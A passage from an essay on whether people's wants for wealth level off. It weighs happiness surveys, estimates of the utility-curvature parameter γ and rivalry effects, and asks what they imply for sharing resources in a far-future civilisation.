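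Donnelly and colleagues also asked the people in the second survey how much more wealth would make them one point happier on a ten-point scale. About 37% said no increase would change their happiness, 22% said they would need twice as much, and 18% said they would need 50% more. The answers did not differ detectably between people with $1 million and people with more than $10 million. So people with more than $10 million were not noticeably more likely to say that extra money would leave their happiness unchanged, though most people in Bain and Bongiorno's study considered $10 million enough for an ideal life.

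### Estimates of γ and the need to extrapolate

Economists also use people's choices, for example about saving and investment, to estimate how quickly the value of extra money falls as people get richer. They usually express the result as a parameter, γ. Utility is logarithmic in money when γ is 1 and has a ceiling only when γ is above 1.

*Relative Risk Aversion* (Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova, 2025) combined 1,021 estimates of relative risk aversion (γ) from 92 studies. The published estimates were too high on average, because some results are more likely to be published than others. After correcting for this, the paper put the mean γ at 1 in economics and between 2 and 7 in finance. The happiness data fit a γ of about 1, if reported happiness is proportional to utility. If γ is constant, utility has a ceiling only when γ is above 1, so whether it has one depends on which evidence one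 trusts.

Government analysts need a value of γ when a policy affects both rich and poor people. Equitable Growth's *Distributional weighting in benefit-cost analysis is practical and effective* (2025) recommends giving a dollar a weight of 5 at an income of about $14,000 and 0.2 at about $140,000. The weight falls 25-fold as income rises tenfold, which implies a γ of about 1.4.

The table shows how much someone on $140,000 a year would need to close 90% of the gap between her present utility and the ceiling.

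| γ | Yearly income needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | no ceiling |
| 1.1 | $1,400 trillion |
| 1.4 | $44 million |
| 2 | $1.4 million |
| 7 | $205,000 |

The last row is hard to believe as a description of what people want, since few people earning $140,000 would say a 47% raise would give them most of what unlimited wealth could. The high estimates from finance may reflect how investors react to risk more than how much they want.

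The other ceilings depend on the curve keeping its shape far beyond the incomes economists have studied. Equitable Growth acknowledges that academics know little about the worth of a dollar outside the range from $14,000 to $140,000, which covers about 85% of American households. If γ were 1.4 within that range and 0.9 above it, the data from within the range would look the same, but there would be no ceiling. If an income of $140,000 then grew by a factor of 10^22, utility would rise by about 630 times as much as it would with a γ of 1.4 throughout.

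Such a change in γ is quite possible, because vast wealth could buy new kinds of things. If utility is quasilinear, vast wealth could also reveal linear wants, for which each extra dollar adds the same amount of utility.

### How the very rich use their money

Billionaires' spending could show whether they have such linear wants, and whether those wants are selfish or moral. If people spent only slightly more on themselves as their fortunes grew from $100 million to $100 billion, and gave the rest to causes, this would suggest that their personal wants level off but their moral wants do not.

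Donnelly and colleagues offer only indirect evidence. They cite some research in which wealthy people were more likely to volunteer and to give money to people in need, and other research in which wealthy people were less charitable. They also report that the rich people in Diener's study thought money made them happier when they used it to help others, and valued the freedom it gave them to choose their friends and leisure.

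Even complete spending records would be hard to interpret, because a large fortune can stay invested for decades. The owner may plan to give it away, leave it to her children or use it to keep control of a company. Someone who never spends her last $90 billion might have no use for it, or she might value the power it gives her and want more.

### Wants that change with wealth, rank and reflection

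Some economists replied to Bain and Bongiorno that people's wants are insatiable because new ones replace those they have satisfied. They cited work by Richard Easterlin and colleagues, based on a large American survey from 1975 to 1991. In *Are people's economic wants insatiable?*, Bain and Bongiorno object that this work used only selected parts of the data. Their own 33-country study found no link between a country's economic development and how many of its people had unlimited wants. This is some evidence against the idea that wants grow with wealth, but even the richest countries are very poor compared with a civilisation that has settled other stars.

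Rivalry is a more serious problem for attempts to satisfy everyone. *Income and Well-Being* reports that higher absolute income weakens negative emotions, but that only higher income relative to other people improves positive ones. If so, rich people are happier partly because they are richer than others, and growth cannot make everyone richer than others. Rivalry could also upset the bargain that gives a satiable group 73 star systems and a linear group the rest. Members of the satiable group might be delighted with 73 systems if their neighbours had 50, but resent the deal if their neighbours had billions.

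Most people have also never considered what they would do with a galaxy. I suspect nearly all would sell any claim they might have to one for $10 million today. After long reflection, some might decide they had sold it far too cheaply, because they had come to want more descendants, more copies of themselves or more happy people in the world. The surveys are therefore better evidence that people would agree to share space now than that their descendants would still be content with the result.

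### From satisfied people to a good future

Even if each person's wants level off completely, the value of a future might not, as in Jones's model. If $10 million buys a nearly ideal life, a total utilitarian has little reason to make anyone richer than that, but has as much reason as before to use the next star system to support more people.

The data are more directly relevant to what is good if value consists only in satisfying the wants of people who exist anyway. Giving $10 million to each of eight billion people would take about 200 times the world's present wealth, but a civilisation using the sun's whole output might produce far more than that. Common-sense utopia could therefore satisfy most people almost fully, as long as they did not mind how much others had. It would still disappoint the minority who wanted as much as they could get.
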